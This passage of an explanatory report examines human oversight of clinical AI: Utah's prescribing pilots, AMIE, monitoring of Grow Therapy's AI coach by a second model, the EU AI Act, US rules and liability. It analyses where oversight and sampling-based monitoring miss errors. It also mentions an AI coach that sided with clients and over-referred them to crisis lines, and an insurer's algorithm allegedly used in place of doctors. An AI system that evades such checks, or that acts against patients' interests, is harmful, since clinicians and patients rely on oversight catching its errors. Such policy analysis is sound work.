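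Clinicians can also control the software by setting limits before it acts or by reviewing a sample of its actions afterwards. Each arrangement takes a different amount of time and lets different errors through.

| When clinicians exercise control | What they do | What their workload depends on | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Set targets, doses and exclusions | Number of patients | Situations the limits did not foresee |
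| During | Approve each output | Number of outputs | Errors the reviewer misses |
| After | Review some outputs | Size of the sample | Errors outside the sample |

### Insulin doses within a clinician's plan

Clinicians supervise UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, mainly by setting limits in advance. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician uses a web portal to choose the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and injections by voice or text, or connects a glucose meter. Software then calculates the dose under the clinician's rule, and the app tells the patient what to take. Unlike an insulin pump, UpDoc does not deliver insulin, so the patient can decline a dose.

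For example, a clinician might start a patient on 10 units a night, set a ceiling of 40, and tell the software to add 2 units every three days while morning glucose stays above the target. If glucose never comes down, the software makes 15 increases over 45 days, all based on the clinician's initial instructions. The ceiling limits the dose, but the software can still raise it for the wrong reason. If the patient's glucose is high because the insulin spoiled in a hot car, the dose will keep rising, and the first injection from a fresh supply could be dangerously large. A clinician who looked at the readings might ask about the insulin.

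The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing system. The clearance summary lists no clinical studies. The company supplied software documentation and usability tests, in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks safely. These tests are evidence that people can operate the app, but not that using it improves their diabetes. However, a narrow program that applies a clinician's own rule doesn't need evidence as strong as one that invents the rule.

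The FDA also agreed in advance to let UpDoc change the default target range for fasting glucose, the number of readings the software averages and the maximum dose that a clinician can enter. UpDoc has to test each change and tell users about it, and it cannot change the core dosing logic. Even so, a clinician who habitually accepts the default could start new patients on a different target after an update, and a higher maximum could let through a typing error that the old one would have blocked. Limits that a clinician sets in advance give her control only while she understands how the software uses them. The clinicians who programmed the defibrillators described earlier, for example, chose a monitoring zone without knowing how it affected the shock logic.

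### A physician between the AI and the patient

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a conversational system that questions patients and works out possible diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which a physician has to authorise any advice. AMIE takes the history by text, and a separate program checks each reply and removes anything that amounts to a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. AMIE then writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads both alongside the full transcript, makes any edits she wants, and either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient herself.

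The clinician can do her oversight hours later, which is why it is called asynchronous. She doesn't have to be present for the interview, often the longest part of a consultation.

In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, Vedadi and colleagues compared AMIE with two groups working under the same restrictions, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and one of early-career primary care physicians. AMIE did better than both at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans, and the whole process also led to better decisions. Overseeing AMIE took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research. The researchers caution that the set-up does not match existing practice and probably underestimates the clinicians, since few doctors have had to interview a patient without saying what might be wrong.

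The physician has the authority and the means to intervene, since no advice reaches the patient until she releases it. Her ability to judge that advice is less secure. She has a transcript but cannot examine the patient, and in Nevada Adam Hart found the dialysis catheter only by examining the woman. She also reads the AI's diagnosis before forming her own, the reverse of the order Sánchez recommends. In the example review screen that Vedadi and colleagues print, AMIE's note failed to mention that the patient might need to go to hospital, and the physician would have had to notice that possibility herself.

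Clinicians can also supervise AI conversations live. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE talked to 100 patients of a Boston clinic in the days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat on a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient seemed likely to harm someone, became very distressed by the chat, faced possible clinical harm or asked to end it. No chat had to be stopped. Afterwards, the physician went over any mistakes with the patient.

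This takes up a physician for the whole of every chat, so it can serve as a safeguard in research but not as a way to treat more people. The clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If 3% of such chats really needed stopping, a run of 100 without one would still happen about one time in 20. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this, which is to divide three by the number of cases in a clean run to estimate the highest rate that is still reasonably possible. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and pregnant patients, so even the 3% figure applies only to a fairly low-risk group.

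### Doctronic's renewals in Utah

Utah is trying to move from having clinicians approve every case to having them review a sample. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company and the company's regulator to set state rules aside for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, while the state collects data. The first clinical agreement, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written.

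The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has signatures from October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label or the bottle. The system checks the prescription with Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, then asks about the drug's effects, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue tests. It may renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

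These limits were set in advance, and they still allowed drugs with serious risks. The original list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, as well as flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them. The state later removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used in some headache pills.

Physician review was to shrink in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician would check each renewal before the pharmacy received it. For the next 1,000, a physician would check each renewal after it went out. From then on, physicians would review 5 to 10% of renewals a month. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since changed the first phase, so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance. This is an improvement because the first 250 patients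 under the old rule might have included only ten people on blood thinners. If physicians found no errors in those ten cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. With no errors in 250 cases, that upper limit falls to about 1.2%.

### The licensing board's objection

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked Utah to suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision rather than paperwork, because somebody has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or new interactions have appeared and whether the drug still works. Without that review, a patient may spend years on outdated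 treatment.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two officials in charge wrote that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal before it was issued. They added that the system asks about everything on the board's list, that they could cancel the pilot at any time, and that the board's role was advisory.

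The pilot's defenders rely mainly on full physician review, but that argument holds only for the first phase because the pilot aims to remove this safeguard. The American College of Physicians objected specifically to the later stage, arguing that agreement between the AI and the reviewing physicians does not by itself establish that the tool is safe to use independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also wrote to the state to argue that renewals need individual judgement.

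The comparison with ordinary practice weakens the objection somewhat. Doctronic's proposal notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and a system that asks eight sets of questions may well be more thorough than a busy doctor clearing her inbox. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison when considering whether to require access to the patient's health record. But some checks must be done in person. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) observes that a pharmacist, unlike Doctronic's system, can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

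### What the early agreement figures show

After the first months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They thought the caution justified in 69% of the cases the AI held back, and excessive in the rest. For 1,000 requests, those percentages come to:

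| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI passed the case on | 193 | 87 | 280 |

The 87 took physicians some time. The 65 matter more because they are renewals the AI would have issued and a physician would not have endorsed. In the second phase, the patients would have the drug before anyone objected. In the third, a 10% sample would include six or seven of the 65, and no physician would look at the rest.

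A disagreement is not necessarily an error, let alone a dangerous one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's own analysis rated the disagreements it had covered so far from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients, and outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to misuse the system might exploit.

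The 91% agreement rate also depends on how the physicians reviewed the requests. If they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, automation bias would push the rate up, and a reviewer who approved everything would produce perfect agreement. Even at face value, 91% is below what Utah requires of Legion Health, which runs a similar renewal pilot and needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's contract makes agreement a benchmark for each phase but sets no minimum, though the state still has to approve the move to the second phase.

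### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI can prescribe to people who have no prescription to renew. Patients scan their faces with a phone and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the service began on 5 October 2026. Physicians review the prescriptions of the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients the AI issues the prescription and a physician reviews it in a weekly batch. After that, physicians check at least 10% once a month. (Nolla's medical adviser told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the middle group would be about 500, perhaps counting the first 100.)

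The limits set in advance for Nolla are much tighter than Doctronic's. Nolla's AI can choose among eight creams, gels and similar products, but no pills. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. In the first stage, two physicians independently review each prescription. To move to the next stage, the company must show at least 95% agreement and no cases in which the AI missed a rule that should have stopped it. Nolla also met with the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

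| Pilot | Reviewed before issue | Reviewed after issue | Long-term review | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (renewals) | First 250, now per group of medicines | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | First phase, October 2026 |
| Legion Health (renewals) | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Not known to have left the first phase |
| Nolla Health (new acne prescriptions) | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month | First stage, begun October 2026 |

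Utah announced two more pilots along with Nolla's, and both begin with clinicians reviewing everything. August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults with chronic conditions. Expect Fitness will draft pelvic floor exercise plans for physical therapists to check, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026, and the state had said that continuing past then would require a new decision.

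Utah has designed a sampling system but has little or no experience using it, so for now its effects can only be estimated with arithmetic.

### What a monthly sample can find

Suppose a pilot in its last stage issues 300 prescriptions a month, physicians review 30 of them, and 0.5% of all prescriptions are seriously wrong. The chance that a month's sample contains at least one seriously wrong prescription is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%. In about six months out of seven, the reviewers would find nothing and could reasonably report that all was well. Over a year, the chance rises to 84%. By then, about 18 patients would have received a seriously wrong prescription, and the samples would have included about two of those prescriptions.

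A fixed percentage works better as the service grows:

| Prescriptions a month | Seriously wrong | Of those, outside a 10% sample | Chance the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 15 | 13.5 | 78% |
| 30,000 | 150 | 135 | Almost 100% |

At 30,000 a month, the reviewers would see about 15 bad prescriptions and could look for what they had in common, perhaps one drug or one question that the software words badly. The company could then fix the fault for later patients. But another 135 patients a month would still have had a wrong prescription that nobody reviewed. Sampling lets people correct the system, but it does very little for the patients whose bad prescriptions were reviewed, and even less for those outside the sample.

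These figures assume that a reviewer recognises every error she is shown. If she recognises half, the 14% falls to 7%. Some errors will be invisible to her because she reads the record that the software compiled. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug or didn't know that their blood pressure had risen, the record looks fine. Following up patients would catch some of these cases. Nolla asks its patients to check in weekly, while Doctronic has a weaker duty, to report harmful outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware".

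Reviewing every prescription shortly after it is issued is a middle ground between approving each one beforehand and checking only a sample. A physician who finds a mistake in a weekly batch can still call the patient, who has used a few days of a 30-day supply. By then an acne cream is unlikely to have done much harm, since its usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but the wrong blood thinner might already have caused a bleed. How much approval a service can safely give up therefore depends heavily on the worst harm that could occur within its preset limits, and sampling is easier to justify under Nolla's limits than under Doctronic's.

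The first stage is also too short to show that serious harm is rare. If none of Nolla's first 100 patients has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If there are still none after 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. Decades of experience with these acne drugs suggests that the rate of harm from the drugs themselves is much lower than 3%, but the pilot has to supply the evidence about the software's own possible failures, such as mistaking another skin disease for acne. The state has added one safeguard that doesn't rely on sampling. A company must report a severe event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription.

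### A doctor's name on the prescription

Every prescription in these pilots carries a licensed physician's name, including those that no physician has read. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a physician approves each renewal "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the system, and that licensing standards for the responsible clinicians have not changed. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's contract, in which the state agrees not to discipline a clinician who relies on the AI, acts solely as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient.

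Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the human in the loop is mostly "symbolic reassurance", which seems fair for such a signature. At the moment of prescribing, the named physician does not know the patient, has spent no time on the case and cannot stop a renewal she has not heard about. The signature could still be meaningful if it made her responsible for the protocol, as a medical director is responsible for standing orders that nurses carry out. She would need the power to change the protocol or suspend the service, but the contract gives the power to end the arrangement to the state and the company.

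Many AI systems may have less supervision than even a 10% sample would provide. A 2026 review found no formal clinician oversight after launch in 12 deployments. Staff may have monitored these systems informally, but informal monitoring produces no error rate and no agreed point at which to switch a system off.

### The case for supervising at scale

Scult and colleagues reply that having clinicians approve every output is symbolic, because they end up signing work they are too tired or too trusting to check. They would focus clinicians' attention where it is most likely to matter. Grow Therapy's clinicians wrote limits for its AI coach that forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. As a client types, a second AI model screens each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If it finds any, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts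 the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Afterwards, another model scores every conversation, and clinicians review those with safety alerts or low scores, unusually long ones, and a random sample of the rest.

Choosing what to review in this way can make a small sample far more useful. In the example of 300 prescriptions, if automatic checks steered half of the seriously wrong ones into the 30 that physicians read, the physicians' monthly chance of seeing at least one would rise from 14% to about 53%, without adding to their work.

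Grow Therapy's reviewers noticed that the system was sending clients who described something like panic to crisis resources unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the threshold. They also found the coach siding with clients in quarrels instead of helping them think about their own part. No single conversation of that kind would have looked like an emergency, and a clinician approving replies one at a time might have let each of them pass.

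The argument against universal approval is stronger than the argument for its replacement. Scult and colleagues did not compare the two, and the company that runs the coach also evaluates its own oversight. Utah now plans to use outside evaluators for its pilots, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Overseeing a coach that is not allowed to prescribe is also a less demanding test than overseeing a system that renews blood thinners.

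Using one model to monitor another also brings back the risk that clinicians will miss what the software doesn't flag. Radiologists in Adnan Taib's study found fewer cancers when the software had marked nothing, and a clinician who reads mainly flagged conversations will rarely see the ones that should have been flagged but weren't. The random sample is the only part of the scheme meant to find them, and if missed crises are as rare as one conversation in 200, the same 14% applies.

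## What the law requires and who is held liable

Utah sets its supervision rules by contract, waiving state law for one company at a time. The European Union requires human oversight in a general statute, the AI Act of 2024, whose strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Most medical AI falls into that class. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and also needs an independent assessment before sale. Devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside this class.

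### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 covers human oversight and mainly binds the provider, usually the manufacturer. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to that job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
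- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

They need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

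Article 14 concerns what an overseer is able to do, so a hospital could comply even if nobody looked at most outputs, as long as somebody could step in. The World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop rule is much stricter. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. It has no such requirement for a diagnosis or a dose.

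Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the Act places the duty on the manufacturer, while the bias arises in the hospital, where fatigue, workload and training all affect it. A manufacturer might conclude that a warning in the manual is enough. That would probably achieve little, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that regulators should instead require measures that make the bias less likely.

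The duty is also hard to enforce. One wrong decision does not prove automation bias. In the Spanish simulation, doctors often made the same mistake as the AI even when they had not seen its suggestion. For many decisions, nobody can establish the right answer. Manufacturers could protect themselves by encouraging users to doubt the system, but Laux and Ruschemeier warn that people may then reject good advice.

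### The hospital's duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use a system, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must report this and suspend its use.

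A European hospital would arguably break this rule if it made Adam Hart responsible for overseeing its sepsis alerts and then let a supervisor force him to follow the protocol. But the hospital could name the supervisor as the overseer instead. She would have the authority and might have the training, even if she had never seen the patient's dialysis catheter.

| Condition of control | Article 14 (manufacturer) | Article 26 (hospital) |
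|---|---|---|
| Ability to judge | Overseers can understand the system and interpret its output | Competence and training |
| Time and attention | Awareness of automation bias | Possibly "support" |
| Authority | Overseers can disregard or override the output | Authority |
| Means of intervening | Overseers can stop the system safely | Duty to suspend a risky system |

The requirements are weakest on time, which neither article mentions. Article 26 leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources when they put the manufacturer's oversight measures into practice. A hospital could assign one well-trained, fully authorised doctor to 400 alerts a day and argue that it had complied. An authority could reply that nobody can effectively oversee that many, but it would have to rely on general wording, since the Act sets no limit on workload.

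### When there is no time to oversee

The AI Act probably does not cover today's implanted defibrillators, because its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. That exclusion would no longer apply if a manufacturer replaced those rules with a learned model, but a shock delivered as quickly as the Dutch cyclist's would leave an overseer no time to interpret the output and override it.

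A strict reading of Article 14 would bar the sale of such a device. A looser reading is more plausible, because the oversight has to suit the system's level of autonomy and the manufacturer has to build in oversight measures only "when technically feasible". Under the looser reading, clinicians would still oversee the device mainly through its settings and could not step in during an episode. Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament noted that a human in the loop is "not feasible in all cases", a point missing from the final recitals.

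The requirement for a safe halt may be more useful for closed-loop devices. Stopping an insulin pump leaves the patient without insulin, and stopping a defibrillator leaves the patient without protection, so neither halt is simply safe. An adaptive brain stimulator that returns to steady stimulation comes much closer to a safe halt. A manufacturer that took the requirement seriously would have to decide in advance what its device should do when the automation stops.

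Article 26 is also poorly suited to devices used at home. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a patient who wears an AI-driven pump has no duty to appoint a competent overseer. It is less clear whether the clinic that prescribed the pump has that duty.

### From 2028, unless the law changes again

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

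Many devices will be exempt for longer. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a new scanner in 2030 whose software was not designed to meet Article 14. The law firm Cooley lists a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could affect some publicly run hospitals.

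The amendment kept medical devices under the full high-risk rules, in addition to existing device law. Parliament had wanted to move all the relevant product laws to a part of the Act with far lighter direct obligations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the final text moved only machinery. The device industry had lobbied for a single set of rules under device law, and MedTech Europe expressed its disappointment in *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

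The industry may still get much of what it wanted. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip particular requirements because device law already protects people equally well. It may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. A hospital might therefore have to appoint a competent overseer for a device that its manufacturer had designed under different oversight rules.

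A separate bill, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would go further, revising device law and amending the AI Act at the same time. CPME (2026), an association of European doctors, reproduces the wording, which would move medical devices to the same part of the Act as machinery, where the requirements are lighter. Articles 14 and 26 would then not apply to them directly.

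On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with six abstentions, for a position that would remove overlapping AI requirements for medical devices and ask the Commission to write tailored ones. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian report on the vote, says members want medical institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with member states would follow. TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection bodies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, though its members earn money from inspections.

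### The American test of independent review

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14. Its law uses the clinician's ability to judge as a test of whether the FDA regulates the software at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment that records such signals.
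- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

Software that reads prostate scans fails the first criterion no matter how well its results are explained. A program that compares a patient's record with published guidelines and shows which guideline it used can meet all four criteria, in which case its maker doesn't need FDA clearance.

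The FDA interprets these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. In the 2022 version, it discussed automation bias and excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, reasoning that people defer more to a machine when they have no time to consider other information. It also treated software that gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options as a device. Since a January 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other criteria.

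The American test therefore covers two of the four conditions, ability to judge and time. But it applies them to the software's design and intended use, so a company can satisfy it even if the doctors using the product never look at the basis for its advice. Showing the basis may not help much, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong diagnoses about as often with GPT-4's reasoning as without it.

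The test gives companies a reason to make their software explain its results. It also leaves the clinician as the main safeguard for the least regulated software. The FDA can require safety evidence for software that does not meet the criteria, but it does not require a doctor to approve each result. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the images.

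### International statements

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* calls for humans to stay in full control of medical decisions under its first principle, protecting human autonomy. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted the same year, says that the final decision on diagnosis and treatment should be "taken always by humans". It allows people to cede control to AI in limited contexts, but says that as a rule they should not cede life-and-death decisions.

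Neither the UNESCO recommendation nor the WHO guidance binds states. Taken literally, the UNESCO rule would exclude a defibrillator that uses machine learning, because each shock is a life-and-death decision that the device makes alone. It would also rule out ordinary automated insulin delivery unless a clinician's choice of target counts as the final decision. The governments that endorsed the recommendation presumably intended neither result.

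### Overriding the AI in front of a jury

Doctors answer to courts as well as regulators, and fear of a lawsuit can affect whether they use the authority they have. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested how potential jurors would treat a radiologist who disagreed with AI. In the study, 1,334 American adults read a short account of a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. They then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

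| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants were significantly more likely to find against the radiologist for dismissing a correct AI flag, by 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. They were not significantly less likely to do so when the AI agreed with the radiologist. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false eliminated the increase in the brain bleed case, but the reduction in the cancer case could have been due to chance.

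The participants read a vignette and answered alone, without the expert testimony, judge's instructions and group deliberation of a real trial. Every vignette also involved a missed diagnosis, so the study cannot show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm.

Still, the risk of being sued gives a radiologist a reason to accept the AI's flags. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans that she would have called normal, and five of them show disease. If she dismisses all 100 flags, she misses disease in five patients, and the record contains a warning about each of them. If she orders another test for all 100, she misses nobody, but 95 people have a test they did not need. Few of those 95 are likely to sue. Accepting the flags may suit patients when the next test is a quick scan and harm them when it is a biopsy.

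An earlier experiment suggests the pressure extends to treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge physicians who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. When the AI advised standard care, accepting the advice reduced the physician's risk of liability. When it advised nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce the risk. A doctor with a good reason to depart from standard care therefore has more reason to fear liability if software has advised against it, much like a doctor who prescribes an opioid despite a high NarxCare score.

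A hospital could take two steps to reduce the legal risk to doctors who override its software with good reason, though neither would help a doctor who had no good reason. It could record how often the software raises false alarms, so that a jury can hear the figure. It could also ask doctors to write down why they overrode the advice, since a reason noted at the time is better evidence than one offered after a lawsuit.

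Omeljančiuk and colleagues criticise arrangements that leave clinicians responsible for outputs they cannot verify. But they also argue that when a tool has been shown to reduce errors at a task, refusing to use it without justification is a professional failure. As software improves, courts may well adopt this view, and clinicians would then need a stronger defence for overriding the software.

### The moral crumple zone

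Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe what happens when people blame the nearest human for the failure of a system that person had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

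One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but the operators thought the valve had closed because of a control room indicator that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying manually at high altitude, had to work out what was wrong.

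The physicians named on Doctronic's prescriptions would be in a similar position once most renewals go out without a physician reading them. Utah's contract protects them from state discipline, but that does not by itself determine the outcome of a patient's lawsuit. Hart would also have been an obvious person to blame if he had followed the protocol and his patient had died.

The idea fits less well when the person could have acted. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking away from the road, so some of the blame was fair, although Uber had given her the nearly impossible job of monitoring a car that seldom required her to intervene. The radiologist in the mock-juror study had even more control, with both the scan and a correct warning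 available.

Some liability should arguably also stay with the individual doctor, since one who could never be liable might check less carefully. Dratsch recommends making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions as a safeguard against automation bias. But the argument for individual liability applies only to errors a doctor has a realistic chance of catching. Blaming her for other errors cannot make her usefully more careful, and it may lead her to order unnecessary tests.

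### Liability for manufacturers and hospitals

The EU's new Product Liability Directive moves some of the burden to manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the patient has shown that it is likely.

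The directive also weakens manufacturers' usual defense that a human was overseeing the software, because their liability to the patient is not reduced when someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage. If defective software recommends a tenfold overdose and a tired doctor approves it, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the doctor or the hospital under national law.

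This does not cover every AI error. Software that misses one cancer in 100 may be as safe as people are entitled to expect, in which case it is not defective, even for the patient whose cancer it missed. A patient harmed by a hospital's poor staffing or badly chosen alert settings still has to rely on national negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some of those claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

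There is a good case for making hospitals liable for such failures. A hospital chooses the software, sets the workload and decides whether a nurse may depart from a protocol, so it controls most of what determines whether an override is possible. Employers are often already liable for their employees' negligence, though many American doctors are not employed by the hospitals where they work. The WHO's 2021 guidance suggests a broader model of collective responsibility for everyone involved in developing and deploying a system, without anyone having to prove fault.

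American law can give manufacturers a reason to keep a doctor in the loop even when she adds little. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or device generally meets its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is then expected to protect the patient. A company selling autonomous software has a weaker claim to that defence, because no doctor makes the decision. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and insure themselves against it. The company behind IDx-DR has accepted liability and carries malpractice insurance for its software's diagnoses.

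## When an insurer or an allocation system holds the decision

A doctor who correctly rejects an algorithm's advice and accepts the legal risk may still be unable to get the patient the treatment, because someone else decides whether to pay for it or who receives a scarce organ.

In the United States, an insurer often decides whether care is paid for. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Traditional Medicare pays doctors' claims directly and seldom requires approval beforehand. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract, usually require approval for expensive care, a process called prior authorization. If a plan refuses, the patient can still get the treatment but has to pay for it, and few families can afford months in a nursing facility.

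### Gene Lokken's rehabilitation

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate leads a lawsuit, filed in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth let a program called nH Predict decide such cases in place of doctors. The program estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with a database of about six million others.

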